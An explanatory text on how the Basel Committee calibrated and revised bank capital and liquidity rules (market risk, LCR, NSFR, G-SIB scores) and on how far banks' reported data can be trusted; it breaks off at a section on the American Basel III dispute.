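Market risk is the risk of losses on the bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives that a bank holds to trade. The Committee first raised the capital requirements for this risk in a hurry after the crisis. Its *Adjustments to the Basel II market risk framework* estimated that they would increase by three to four times on average for large international banks. The Committee then spent several years on a more coherent replacement, which it issued in January 2016.

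The Committee estimated that the 2016 version would raise market-risk requirements by a further 40% on weighted average and by 22% for the median bank. The average was higher because some banks with large requirements faced unusually big increases. Banks were supposed to apply the rules from 2019.

Two problems emerged as banks prepared and the half-yearly data came in. The standardised approach required more capital for some ordinary risks than the Committee had intended, though part of the estimated increase came from banks that had filled gaps with very conservative assumptions. The other problem was with the test a trading desk had to pass before the bank could use its own model for that desk.

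The test compared the daily profit or loss according to the risk model with the figure from the bank's full pricing system. One condition was that the variance of the difference had to be below 20% of the variance of the desk's actual results. This meant that a desk could fail because it hedged well. Suppose a desk's daily results typically vary by €10m and the model's error by €1m. Variance is the square of these amounts, so the ratio is 1/100, or 1%, and the desk passes. If the desk then hedges most of its risk, its results vary by only €2m. With the same error, the ratio is 1/4, or 25%, and the desk fails.

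In December 2017 the GHOS postponed the rules to 2022, partly so that the Committee could review the calibration. In March 2018 the Committee proposed cutting the standard risk weights for interest rates by 20% to 40%, and those for shares and currencies by 25% to 50%. The final version of January 2019 cut the weights for interest rates by 30% and for currencies by 50%, and left those for shares unchanged. It also replaced the faulty test and added an intermediate zone, so that a desk that narrowly fails must hold extra capital instead of immediately losing permission to use its model.

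The Committee estimated that the 2019 version would raise requirements by a weighted average of 22%, compared with 40% for the 2016 version. Both increases are measured against the post-crisis rules then in force, so the recalibration lowered the requirement by about 13% (1 − 1.22 ÷ 1.40). The 22% figure reported in 2016 was a median, so it is not comparable with the 2019 average.

Data influenced the outcome more here than in the other two cases. The data showed that the model test failed well-hedged desks, which no negotiation would have revealed, and once the members knew this, they had little reason to defend the test. The data less clearly explain the size of the cuts. The Committee consulted on ranges wide enough to allow very different outcomes, while banks were pressing for relief, and then picked points within them.

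## How were liquidity ratios set before banks had ever reported them?

The Basel Committee set provisional liquidity ratios in 2010, based on a stress scenario, and gave itself several years to collect data and revise them. There was no agreed international measure of liquidity, so the Committee had no past figures for calibrating the ratios, whereas it could consult records of past bank losses when setting capital requirements.

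A bank runs short of liquidity when it cannot find the cash to pay what it owes today, even if its loans are sound and its capital is ample. This happened to well-capitalized banks in 2007–09, when the markets in which banks borrow large sums from each other and from investors froze. The Committee's first chairman had named liquidity, alongside solvency, as its main concern in 1974. But *The Liquidity Coverage Ratio a decade on* (Doerr and Drehmann, 2026) reports that the Committee issued only guidance until the crisis: an analytical toolkit in 1992, 14 voluntary principles in 2000 and a new set of principles in 2008.

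### What the two ratios measure

The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) tests whether a bank could get through a month of severe stress:

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The minimum is 100%. Cash, central bank reserves and highly rated government bonds count in full as liquid assets. Other securities count at a discount of at least 15% and may make up at most 40% of the total. The bank calculates outflows by multiplying each type of deposit and other funding by an outflow rate, the share the Committee assumes will leave within the 30 days. It then subtracts the payments it expects to receive, up to 75% of the outflows.

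The month is meant to give a central bank time to find out whether a bank that is short of cash is solvent, which may take weeks. The central bank should lend to the bank only if it is solvent.

Suppose Bank G has €13bn of liquid assets, €100bn of deposits from households and €20bn from companies, and expects €4bn of inflows. The outflow rate for household deposits is 5%. The table changes only the rate for company deposits:

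| Assumed outflow rate, companies | Outflow, households | Outflow, companies | Net outflow after inflows | LCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | €5bn | €15bn | €16bn | 81% |
| 60% | €5bn | €12bn | €13bn | 100% |
| 40% | €5bn | €8bn | €9bn | 144% |

With the same customers and bonds, Bank G is €3bn short at a 75% outflow rate and has €4bn to spare at 40%. The outflow rates therefore matter at least as much as the 100% minimum, although the minimum gets most of the attention.

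The net stable funding ratio (NSFR) covers a longer period, about a year:

NSFR = available stable funding ÷ required stable funding

The bank weights each source of funding by how likely it is to stay, so capital counts in full and a loan from another bank due next month counts for little or nothing. It weights each asset by how much lasting funding the asset needs, so a ten-year loan has a high weight and a government bond a low one. The weighted funding must again be at least 100% of the weighted assets.

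### A scenario instead of a record

The outflow rates came from a scenario that combined many of the shocks of the crisis. According to Doerr and Drehmann, some household depositors leave, lenders stop renewing part of the bank's short-term funding, and customers draw on credit lines the bank has promised them. Rating agencies also downgrade the bank by three notches, which obliges it to hand over more collateral.

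The Basel Committee published its first version of the two liquidity ratios in December 2009 and asked banks for figures in its comprehensive study of 2010. By the end of that year it had revised both ratios significantly. It said the changes were based on further analysis, comments from the industry and the first results of the study, and that it wanted a scenario that was severe but not the worst case.

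The study could only partly inform that choice. A bank's return shows how much money companies keep at the bank on a given date, but not how much of it would leave in a panic. The members could use the returns to compare what rates of 75% and 60% would cost the banks, but they had to rely on past crises and their own judgement to decide which rate was realistic.

### The first measurements

After the revision the Committee went back to the banks for extra data, and 169 of them supplied enough to calculate the LCR under the new text. For the NSFR the number was 166. The half-yearly monitoring started with data for June 2011, so the first two measurements are 18 months apart:

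| | Group 1 average | Group 2 average | Shortfall, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCR, end-2009 | 83% | 98% | €1.73trn |
| LCR, June 2011 | 90% | 83% | €1.76trn |
| NSFR, end-2009 | 93% | 103% | €2.89trn |
| NSFR, June 2011 | 94% | 94% | €2.78trn |

At the end of 2009, 46% of the banks already met the LCR minimum and 43% met the NSFR minimum. The LCR and NSFR shortfalls cannot be added, because a bank that replaces one-month borrowing with three-year bonds improves both ratios.

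Deposits from households and small businesses made up less than 10% of assumed outflows at the large Group 1 banks. Unsecured funding from other financial institutions made up 28%, and collateral calls, securitisations and the banks' own maturing debt another 25%. Changing the assumed outflow rate for household deposits would therefore hardly affect the average large bank. It would matter more at Group 2 banks, where households and small businesses made up 18% of assumed outflows.

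The Committee warned that supervisors in different countries had interpreted the liquidity instructions differently, and that some of the data were not comparable across banks even after it had clarified the definitions. It gave no such warning about the capital figures. One would expect this difference, since banks had calculated capital ratios for two decades but nobody had ever asked them to sort their deposits in this way.

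The Group 2 average probably fell from 98% to 83% because of these problems and a change in the sample, which went from 169 Group 2 banks to 109. Smaller banks are unlikely to have become so much less liquid in 18 months.

The size of the shortfall is more informative. Over the same period, Group 1 banks cut their capital shortfall at the 4.5% minimum by about three-quarters, while the liquidity shortfall stayed at about 3% of the banks' total assets. Banks had until 2015 to meet the LCR and knew the Committee might still change it, so many probably waited.

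### The observation period and the revision of January 2013

When the Committee settled the Basel III text in December 2010, it set an observation period for both ratios and added a clause allowing it to review them for unintended consequences (Basel Committee, 2010). Banks would report the ratios every six months before having to meet them. The LCR was due to become binding in 2015 and the NSFR in 2018.

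The review began early. According to Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, banks criticized the LCR as too strict, and in 2011 the Committee said it would revisit it. In January 2012 the GHOS confirmed that it was examining a few key aspects of the LCR but would keep the underlying approach. A year later, on 6 January 2013, it unanimously endorsed a revised version. BIS's *Complete set of agreed changes to the formulation* gives the old and new numbers, of which these are the main ones:

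| | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outflow rates** | | |
| Certain fully insured household deposits | 5% | 3% |
| Deposits from companies and public bodies, fully insured | 40% | 20% |
| Deposits from companies and public bodies, other | 75% | 40% |
| Unused liquidity lines to companies and public bodies | 100% | 30% |
| Unused credit and liquidity lines to other banks | 100% | 40% |
| Maturing secured loans from central banks | 25% | 0% |
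| **Share of value that counts as liquid** | | |
| Company bonds rated A+ to BBB− | 0% | 50% |
| Certain shares | 0% | 50% |
| Certain mortgage-backed securities rated AA or higher | 0% | 75% |

The deposit rates for companies and public bodies apply only to "non-operational" deposits, meaning money not kept at the bank for payments and similar services. The newly admitted securities may not exceed 15% of a bank's liquid assets.

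The GHOS also changed the timetable. The LCR would still start in January 2015, but at a minimum of 60%, rising by 10 points a year to 100% in January 2019. The GHOS confirmed that a bank may use its liquid assets in a crisis and let the ratio fall below the minimum, because otherwise the assets would be of no use when the bank needed them.

Neither the announcement nor the list of changes includes an estimate of how the changes affected the average ratio, but the 2010 study allows a rough calculation. For every €100 of outflows, Group 1 banks had €22.20 of inflows, which left €77.80 to cover. Their LCR of 83% implies about €64.60 of liquid assets. Deposits and other unsecured funding from companies, public bodies and similar customers accounted for €25.60 of the €100. If the 75% rate had applied to all of this funding, cutting the rate to 40% would have reduced the net outflow to about €65.90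 and raised the ratio to 98%. If banks had also held enough of the newly admitted securities to reach the 15% limit, the ratio would have been 115%.

These figures are upper limits for the two changes, because some of the funding already had a lower rate and few banks would have held that many of the new securities. Even so, the revision could have closed most or all of the average gap without any bank buying government bonds.

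### Correction or concession

The official explanation is that the Committee had learned more. BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision endorses revised liquidity standard* (2013) said the new rates would "better reflect actual experience in times of stress". Some details fit this explanation. The Committee had planned the review since 2010, before it had any half-yearly returns. Some changes were stricter on banks, including a 100% outflow for additional risks on derivatives and a clearer treatment of brokerage services that generally increased outflows. René van Wyk, a Committee member from South Africa, described the work as a matter of "calibration points and technical calculations" in GlobalCapital's *Basel Mulls Changes To Liquidity Regs*.

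The trade press gave a different account. GlobalCapital's *Basel Said To Eye Relaxing Liquidity Regs* reported that a growing number of members were considering a softer ratio after banks complained that they would have to cut lending sharply. Caiger-Smith's *Banks cheer as Basel waters down LCR plans* reported that bank shares surged and the industry cheered when the changes came out. Mervyn King, who chaired the GHOS, was also open about the economic motive, saying that the phased timetable and the freedom to use the liquid assets would keep the standard from hindering a recovery.

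The half-yearly data showed that many banks were far below 100%, which was a reason to worry about the cost of the rule, but they did not show whether the rule exaggerated the danger. The "actual experience" must have come from somewhere else, probably from supervisors' records of 2007–09. The 2013 announcement does not give the outflows behind any of the new rates, so an outsider can't tell whether 40% describes company deposits better than 75% does.

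The zero rate for loans from central banks makes sense without any data, because a central bank is unlikely to call in its loans to a bank during a run. The 60% starting point was a decision to spare banks and borrowers during a weak recovery, not a correction, since no fact about how depositors behave could justify a lower minimum in 2015 than in 2019. The cut from 75% to 40% for company deposits probably raised the average ratio more than any other new outflow rate, and it could be either a correction or a concession.

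The concession may not have been a mistake, because the banks' complaint had some substance. In their survey of the research, Doerr and Drehmann found that banks meet the LCR mainly by holding more central bank reserves and government bonds, and that they tend to lend less as a result. Researchers still disagree about how much credit the economy has lost.

### The stable funding ratio took longer

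In January 2013 the GHOS made reviewing the NSFR a priority for the next two years. The NSFR's later deadline of 2018 left time for the review. The NSFR also affects more of a bank's business than the LCR does, because it weights every asset and every source of funding.

The Committee consulted on a revised version in January 2014 and issued the final standard that October. The revision relaxed several weights. Stable household deposits now counted as 95% stable instead of 90%, which would give Bank G another €5bn of available funding. Loans to households with less than a year to run needed 50% stable funding instead of 85%. But the 2010 version had required no stable funding for loans of less than a year to other financial institutions. The 2014 version required 10% or 15% for such loans of up to six months, and 50% for those of six months to a year.

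This revision looks less like a simple loosening, because its tougher weights applied to the short-term lending between financial firms that had dried up in the crisis. The Committee kept the start date of January 2018.

### What the runs of 2023 did to the assumptions

In March 2023 depositors tested the outflow rates. Four banks with total assets of about $900bn failed or needed rescue within 11 days, and a fifth closed on 1 May. The Basel Committee's *The 2023 banking turmoil and liquidity risk* (2024) compared their outflows with those of banks that had run into trouble in 2007–08:

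| Bank | Share of deposits lost | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 85% | 2 |
| First Republic, 2023 | 57% | 90 |
| Silicon Valley Bank UK, 2023 | 30% | 1 |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | 25% | 7 |
| Signature Bank, 2023 | 20% | 1 |
| Northern Rock, 2007 | 20% | 4 |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 10% | 10 |
| IndyMac, 2008 | 8% | 14 |
| LCR assumptions, by type of deposit | 3–40% | 30 |

The figure for Silicon Valley Bank includes withdrawals that its managers expected on the second day, before the authorities closed it. First Republic lost 37% of its deposits in two business days in March, which the 90-day figure does not show.

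Bank G has an LCR of 144% under the 2013 rate for companies. If it lost deposits as fast as Credit Suisse did, €30bn would leave in a week, more than twice its liquid assets.

Washington Mutual and IndyMac lost about the share of deposits that the ratio assumes a bank will lose from its less stable household deposits over 30 days, but they lost it in two weeks or less. So "actual experience" did include losses of that size. It also included Northern Rock, however, which lost a fifth of its deposits in four days, five years before the Committee lowered the rates in 2013.

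The Basel Committee lists several limits to this comparison. Credit Suisse was the only bank in the table that had to meet the LCR. The others might have held more liquid assets or relied less on large uninsured deposits if the rule had applied to them. Governments stepped in within days, so nobody knows how much money would have left in 30 days. The sources also define deposits differently. A fair comparison for each bank would use an average of the LCR rates, weighted by that bank's mix of funding.

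Credit Suisse also needed cash for purposes that the LCR leaves out. Other banks and clearing houses demanded more money before they would settle its payments, and customers' incoming payments arrived late while the bank kept paying on time to avoid alarming anyone. The Committee estimates that these extra needs came to almost 100% of the net outflows that the LCR assumed for the parent bank. The bank's NSFR did not show the danger either. It rose from 126% in the third quarter of 2021 to 136% a year later, and was still 117% at the end of 2022, less than three months before the rescue.

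The members seem to disagree about what follows from this, since the report sets out two opposing views. One is that the LCR's outflow rates and the range of risks it covers should be reviewed. The other is that the standards are adequate, that countries should apply them properly, and that no liquidity rule can stop every run when customers can move their money by phone. The figures for Bank G support the second view. If the LCR assumed that 25% of all deposits would leave, the bank would need €26bn of liquid assets instead of €9bn, and it could not lend that money to anyone. This is a reason to accept that some runs will exceed the assumptions, but it does not show that 3% or 40% is the right outflow rate.

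So far the Committee has moved cautiously. In 2024 *Basel Committee reviewing design of liquidity ratios*, an article on Risk.net, reported that the review could change some assumptions or end with no action. In May 2026 the Committee agreed to consider targeted updates to its 2008 principles for managing liquidity risk, which guide banks and supervisors but set no minimum ratio. *Ủy ban Basel lưu ý một số rủi ro đối với* (2026), a Vietnamese financial news report by CafeF, says that the Committee completed that assessment at its meeting on 18 November and agreed to consult on revisions in December. The Committee also planned to consult in November on changes to the LCR, but CafeF describes these as technical, which suggests that the main outflow rates will not change.

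The United States may change its own version of the LCR first. Bautzer (2026), in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window*, reported in October that American regulators planned to include the discount window, the Federal Reserve's lending facility for banks, in the ratio. In 2013 the GHOS presented the LCR as a way to stop central banks from becoming the "lender of first resort", but it also asked for more work on how the ratio should treat central bank facilities. If banks can count what they could borrow from the Federal Reserve, their ratios will rise even though the assumed outflows stay the same.

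Better data may not produce agreement on the rates. Banks have now reported their LCRs for 15 years, though almost all of those reports describe banks that were not suffering a run. Doerr and Drehmann still find no consensus on the right outflow rates for deposits in an age of digital banking.

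## How far can the banks' figures be trusted?

The banks' figures show whether a reform would raise their capital requirements by a lot or a little, but they are much less reliable for small differences. In November 2025 the Basel Committee estimated, from end-2024 data, that the final Basel III rules would raise large banks' Tier 1 requirements by 1.4%. Its March 2026 report gave 2.8% for the same date. Both figures support the conclusion that the rules would not raise the total by much, but neither is reliable enough to settle an argument over half a percentage point.

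Adding more banks to the sample reduces random errors but not errors that the banks share. If 100 banks of equal size each misjudge their requirement by about 10%, some too high and some too low, the mistakes mostly cancel and the average is off by about 1%. If all 100 overstate it by 10%, the average is 10% too high, and adding another 100 banks that overstate it by the same amount would not improve it.

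### A reason to exaggerate

A bank that dislikes a proposed rule has a reason to report a high cost, because the members may then soften the rule. But a single bank gains little by exaggerating. If a bank that accounts for 2% of all large banks' minimum required capital (MRC) adds ten percentage points to its estimated increase, the average rises by only 0.2 points. The bank also risks its supervisor noticing, and its competitors share any benefit.

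The temptation to exaggerate is greater in a business with few banks. If the same bank has half the market for a type of derivative, its exaggeration raises the estimate for that type by five points. Banks can also together raise a figure without planning to, for example if they all read an unclear draft in the most cautious way.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that banks do it, and some banks have a motive to understate their shortfalls, because a bank that reports a large one invites its supervisor to ask how it plans to fill the gap. A supervisor who finds an inflated estimate can't easily tell whether the bank was exaggerating or just being careful, because the return doesn't record what the bank believed.

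A consistent exaggeration passes the workbook's automatic checks, so the supervisor's knowledge of the bank is a better defence. The supervisor can check the figures under current rules against the bank's regular reports, so only the figures under the proposed rules could be made up. Once the country adopts the rule, the bank has to calculate its real requirement, and a supervisor who has kept the figures it submitted for the study can see how far off they were. By then it is too late to correct the rule, but a bank that expects the comparison has a reason to report honestly.

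### Two cautious banks

Overly cautious estimates can distort an average as much as exaggerated ones. In April 2020 the Committee reported on data for the end of June 2019, in which two G-SIBs stood out because of "overly conservative assumptions" about the revised market-risk rules. According to the report's abstract, reproduced in the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D500*, the Committee replaced both banks' market-risk estimates with zero change. With this adjustment, the estimated increase in Tier 1 MRC for Group 1 banks under the final rules was 2.5%, compared with 2.8% using the two banks' own estimates.

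Two of the 105 Group 1 banks therefore accounted for more than a tenth of the estimated impact. Their estimates could still have been plausible. If the two banks made up 4% of the group's total requirement, an overall increase of 7.5% at each would raise the average by 0.3 points.

Zero is a crude substitute. The Committee estimated that the new rules would raise market-risk requirements on average, so the two banks would probably have had some increase too. If the other banks' figures were right, the best estimate was between 2.5% (with the zeros) and 2.8% (without them), and the Committee helpfully published both. The substitution also affects the trend. The estimate for the end of 2018 was 3.0%, so the impact fell by 0.5 points with the zeros and by only 0.2 points without them. If the two banks had made the same assumptions in 2018, most of the apparent fall came from the substitution.

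Market risk is an obvious place for this problem, because banks have to estimate the results of models and tests that many of them have not finished building. It is also large enough to affect the overall result. At the end of 2024, it contributed 1.2 percentage points to a total increase of 1.4% in Group 1 banks' Tier 1 requirements, according to the Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024* (2025).

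The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022), which used a decade of data, took a more mechanical approach. Its annex warns that extreme values may reflect misreporting or mergers. For most variables, the Committee replaced values above the 99th percentile with the 99th percentile value, and values below the 1st percentile with the 1st percentile value. If some values were still more than five standard deviations from the median, it used the 95th and 5th percentiles instead. The same rule applies to every bank, so officials don't have to decide which bank has been too cautious.

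The Committee did not trim the capital and liquidity ratios themselves, because most banks with a shortfall are at the extreme low end and it wanted to study those banks. The data therefore include a CET1 ratio of 122% and liquidity coverage ratios from 0.03% to 7,499%. Some of these may be real. A bank with €7.5bn of liquid assets and expected net outflows of €0.1bn would have a ratio of 7,500%. But such values make a simple average misleading. The mean liquidity coverage ratio was 197%, while the median was 140%.

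### Corrections after publication

The Basel Committee republished its end-2024 results on 18 November 2025 after one jurisdiction corrected a simple mistake. The correction changed the average impact of the final rules on Group 1 banks, the figure that most readers look at first. The revised press release, *Basel III risk-based capital ratios increase* (2025), puts it at 1.4%, compared with 1.8% six months earlier. The notice doesn't name the jurisdiction or describe the error.

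The revised release still contains a smaller error. It gives the sample as 176 banks, with 116 in Group 1 and 59 in Group 2, but the two groups add up to 175.

The change from 1.4% to 2.8% came four months later and had other causes. The Basel Committee's *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly* (2026) warns that figures for the previous period "may differ slightly" from those in the last report, because some banks had updated their earlier data and because the Committee had begun to include additional national requirements to give a clearer picture of how much capital banks aim to hold. A doubling is more than a slight difference, but if the added requirements explain most of it, the two figures differ mainly because they measure somewhat different things, rather than because the old one was wrong.

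Resubmission works well for monitoring, because a wrong figure does little harm if the Committee replaces it in the next round. It works less well for calibration, because a correction may come after the decision. In 2010, the governors decided on the main ratios in September, so a correction in November would have been too late.

### Banks that respond to the rule

An accurate return can still give a poor forecast, because the study keeps balance sheets fixed, while a bank like Bank A may sell loans instead of raising capital. The study then overstates how much capital the bank has to raise and misses the effects of the sale. The bank's borrowers have to deal with another lender, who may charge more, and if the buyer is an insurer or a fund, the loans may leave the banking system. Even if the bank needs little extra capital, the rule may therefore be costly for others.

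The Committee is probably wise not to predict these responses in its impact studies. Forecasting how 100 banks would rearrange their business would add a large, uncertain assumption to every figure, and the members would argue about the assumption.

### The same loans, rated by many banks

Two banks can report honestly and still give different figures for the same loan, because each uses its own risk model. The US agencies saw this in QIS 4, when they asked several banks about identical loans. In 2013 the Basel Committee made the same kind of comparison internationally.

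For its July 2013 analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, the Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same set of governments, banks and companies. They estimated how likely each borrower was to default and how much the lender would lose if it did. The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about the level of risk. The Committee then estimated how each bank's capital ratio would change if it used the median bank's risk weights for these kinds of lending. From a starting point of 10%, the outliers' ratios changed by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most banks' ratios changed by less.

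Two percentage points in either direction is a large difference. A bank with €10bn of capital has a ratio of 8% if its models produce RWA of €125bn, and 12% if they produce €83bn. At the extremes, one bank's models could produce RWA about 50% higher than another's for the same loans.

A common test is useful because a bank's published average cannot separate risky borrowers from cautious models. Take two banks with these average risk weights:

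| | Own loans | Test portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Bank H | 40% | 45% |
| Bank J | 60% | 50% |

The banks' average risk weights on their own loans differ by 20 percentage points. Bank H's weights are 10% lower than Bank J's on the test portfolio, where the loans are identical. If Bank J measured risk as Bank H does, its own average would be 54%, so about 6 of the 20 points come from measurement. The other 14 reflect Bank J's riskier borrowers, which is a difference that a risk-sensitive rule is supposed to produce. This calculation assumes that the banks differ on their other loans as they do on the test portfolio. The Committee made the same assumption to calculate capital ratios.

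In a separate analysis of more than 100 banks, the Committee found that up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk-weighted assets came from differences in what the banks held. This partly supports the models, but the rest of the variation, at least a quarter, is large enough to change which banks look strong.

The test has two weaknesses. Governments, banks and large companies rarely default, so banks have little data on them and more room to disagree. The spread might be different for mortgages. The test also measures agreement rather than accuracy. If every bank had based its model on the same ten calm years, their answers would all be close together and too low.

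In Europe, the EBA now makes this comparison every year in a benchmarking exercise under Article 78 of the Capital Requirements Directive, in which banks apply their models to common portfolios. A national supervisor has to investigate a bank whose results differ greatly from its peers'. If the bank's model understates its capital requirement and differences in risk don't explain the shortfall, the supervisor has to make the bank correct it. The 2013 study named no banks in its published results and carried no power to make any bank change its model.

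### Smaller on the last day of the year

Banks can also change what the authorities measure. The clearest case is the score that decides which banks are G-SIBs and how much extra capital each must hold. The Basel Committee says it calculates the scores from year-end data that banks supply and national authorities validate.

The score has five equally weighted parts: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, complexity, and services that other banks could not easily replace. They use 13 indicators in total. A bank's score on each indicator is essentially its share of the total for a large sample of banks. A bank whose combined score reaches 130 basis points, or 1.3%, normally becomes a G-SIB, and higher scores put it in buckets with larger capital buffers.

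Ten of the 13 indicators are amounts on a single date, such as the volume of derivatives outstanding. A bank can cut these in late December and rebuild them in January, a practice known as window dressing. Because the scores are shares, this also harms banks that do nothing. In this example, Bank K reduces its derivatives for a few days around the year-end:

| | Normal amount | Share | Year-end amount | Share |
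|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank K | 200 | 20.0% | 150 | 15.8% |
| Bank L | 200 | 20.0% | 200 | 21.1% |
| All others | 600 | 60.0% | 600 | 63.2% |

Bank L now looks more important to the financial system than Bank K, although for most of the year they are the same size.

Officials had trouble proving that this happened. Most banks' financial years end on 31 December and markets are seasonal, as the investment site Hedge Fund Alpha points out, so a bank may shrink in December simply because its customers trade less. In March 2024 the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) reported evidence of deliberate reductions. It warned that these could put banks in the wrong bucket or cause the Committee to misidentify which banks are G-SIBs. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reported that the adjustments were particularly large in derivatives,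 and that window dressing accounted for about half of the year-end contractions in the Committee's research. The rest presumably reflected ordinary seasonal changes in business.

The evidence came from a quantitative impact study, according to the title of the accompanying working paper by Naylor, Corrias and Welz. Apparently, the data banks submitted for this study, which couldn't affect their scores, exposed what they did in the separate exercise that could affect them.

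The industry associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA replied that they did not believe the proposal rested on robust evidence of window dressing. They had an interest in that answer, because higher scores can raise their members' capital requirements. But the estimate of "half" is open to question, because it depends on how much the banks would have shrunk without the rule, which nobody can observe directly.

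The Committee proposed to replace year-end values with averages over the year, and it preferred daily averages to monthly or quarterly ones. The reason is easy to see with Bank K. Suppose each reduction from 200 to 150 lasts five days:

| Basis for the indicator | Bank K shrinks at year-end only | Bank K shrinks at every reporting date |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 150 | 150 |
| Average of quarter-ends | 187.5 | 150 |
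| Average of month-ends | 195.8 | 150 |
| Daily average | 199.3 | 150, but only by staying smaller all year |

If scores used monthly or quarterly averages, a determined bank could still lower its score by shrinking briefly at each reporting date, but with daily averages it would have to actually become smaller.

Daily figures are costly to produce, and some items, such as assets without a market price, are hard to value every day. The Committee therefore asked whether less important banks could use less frequent averages. It also wanted banks to submit monthly or quarterly averages alongside the daily ones to check the data. Under the 2024 proposal, banks would have started reporting averages on a best-efforts basis in January 2026, a year before the new method took effect.

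The Basel Committee was still taking stock of the work in May 2026. It did not publish final amendments against window dressing until 16 October, when it also published a consultation on its wider review of the G-SIB method (Basel Committee, 2026). Some national regulators had already decided to act by themselves, according to the Risk.net article *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*.

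### Figures with consequences for one bank

A G-SIB score affects a bank more immediately than an impact study does. In the 2026 list, BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and its buffer rose from 1.5% to 2%, while Japan's MUFG moved down and its buffer fell from 1.5% to 1% (Gandel, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). The new buffers apply from January 2028. Neither move was necessarily related to window dressing. But for a bank with RWA of €700bn, half a percentage point is €3.5bn of capital, enough to justify considerable rearranging of its balance sheet in December.

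A bank that completes an impact study changes nothing about its own requirement that year, and the direction in which it might want to shade the numbers is different too:

| Figure | What it affects | A bank gains from a figure that is |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of a proposed rule | A future rule for all banks | Too high |
| Estimates from its own risk model | Its own requirement now | Too low |
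| G-SIB indicators at year-end | Its own buffer about two years later | Too low |

Banks with exposures above €200bn must publish all 13 G-SIB indicators, and national authorities check them, yet the Committee still found window dressing, which can occur even if the published values are accurate for 31 December. Confidential impact figures receive less outside scrutiny, but a bank also has much less to gain from distorting them. If the Committee ever used these figures to set individual banks' requirements, banks would have more to gain from distorting them, and the Committee would need stronger checks.

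### What happened after the estimates

The 2022 evaluation is a partial test of the early figures, because it follows banks for years after the Committee announced Basel III in December 2010. If those figures reflected real weaknesses, the banks with the lowest ratios should have raised them the most.

They did. The Basel Committee estimated how much more a bank's ratio rose for every percentage point by which it had started lower, after allowing for economic growth, interest rates and market volatility:

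| Ratio | Extra rise after one year | Extra rise after five years |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio | 0.21 points | 0.40 points |
| Leverage ratio | 0.20 points | 0.24 points |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 0.20 points | 0.61 points |
| Net stable funding ratio | 0.15 points | 0.61 points |

If two banks began with CET1 ratios of 6% and 10%, the weaker one would gain about 1.6 points more than the stronger one over five years, closing 40% of the gap.

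Poor data could produce part of this pattern. The starting ratios come from the first half of 2011 for capital and the second half of 2012 for liquidity, when banks were new to the exercise. If a bank reported 6% when its true ratio was 7%, its next accurate return would show a false improvement. Such errors make banks that reported low ratios seem to catch up and banks that reported high ones seem to fall back. The extra rise after five years is largest for the two liquidity ratios, where the early data were weakest, so some of it may well not be real.

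The timing gives some reason to think that banks were reacting to the international agreement itself. When the analysis dated the four reforms from each country's own announcement and considered them together, the extra rise in the CET1 ratio after five years was only 0.15 points, and the effect on the stable funding ratio was slightly negative. The Committee suggests that many banks had begun to adapt before their own governments announced the rules. Early adaptation would also explain why a static study goes out of date so quickly.

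The evaluation was also missing data. The Committee wanted to know how far each bank was above its individual requirement, but it could calculate this for only 20 banks for the start of the period, 2011 to 2021, so it used the CET1 ratio instead. Data on that ratio were available for 192 banks for at least half of the period, but for only 50 banks for all of it.

The shortfalls have disappeared. The 2010 study found that Group 1 banks were €577bn short of the CET1 they needed to reach the 7% level. According to the Basel Committee, no bank in the sample had a regulatory capital shortfall at the end of 2024, and Group 1 banks' CET1 capital had grown from €1,357bn in June 2011 to €3,336bn. The banks closed the gap largely by adding capital rather than by shrinking.

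This outcome doesn't show whether €577bn was correct. The study measured what banks lacked at the end of 2009, and a bank that later raised the money may have lacked more or less than it reported. To check the estimate, someone would have to recalculate the individual returns with the better data and settled definitions that came later.

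## Who can check a rule that rests on secret data?

Only someone with the data each bank submitted could redo such a calculation, and everyone who has that data either helped make the rule or must obey it. Legislators, academics, investors and campaigners have only the published totals.

Even accurate totals across banks are often not enough to check a capital requirement. Large American banks currently calculate their RWA by two methods, one with standard weights and one with their own models, and the higher requirement applies. Suppose Bank M has RWA of $100bn under standard weights and $80bn under its models, and Bank N has the reverse. Each must hold capital against $100bn, which makes $200bn in total. An outsider with only the combined totals sees $180bn under either method and understates the requirement by a tenth.

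### What secrecy buys, and what it costs

Confidentiality persuades banks to take part. If the Committee published returns by name, a bank that expected a shortfall would have good reason to stay out, and the study would lose the banks it most needs. Confidentiality also makes banks more candid. Bank A can tell its supervisor that a draft rule would leave it €0.8bn short, but depositors who read the same figure might think the bank was already in trouble. The returns also contain commercial secrets, such as how much a bank lends to each type of borrower and how risky it considers each type.

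The reasons for keeping the data secret weaken with time. A bank's balance sheet from 2009 is of little use to a competitor today, so the Committee could in principle open old returns to researchers after ten years or so, though national secrecy laws might not allow it.

The main drawback is that outsiders cannot repeat the work. For example, the Committee corrected its end-2024 results because of a mistake that no reader of the totals could have located. Confidentiality also leaves much of the public argument about numbers to the banks, because an outsider who thinks the official estimate is wrong has no figure to put in its place. Banks have their own figures, and so do trade associations whose members share data with them.

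### The American dispute over the final Basel III rules

American law gives outsiders more ways to check a rule than the Basel process does. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments on them, and courts have generally expected agencies to disclose the main data behind a proposal. The Basel Committee also consults the public, but it has no legal personality, so a critic could hardly sue it for withholding its data.

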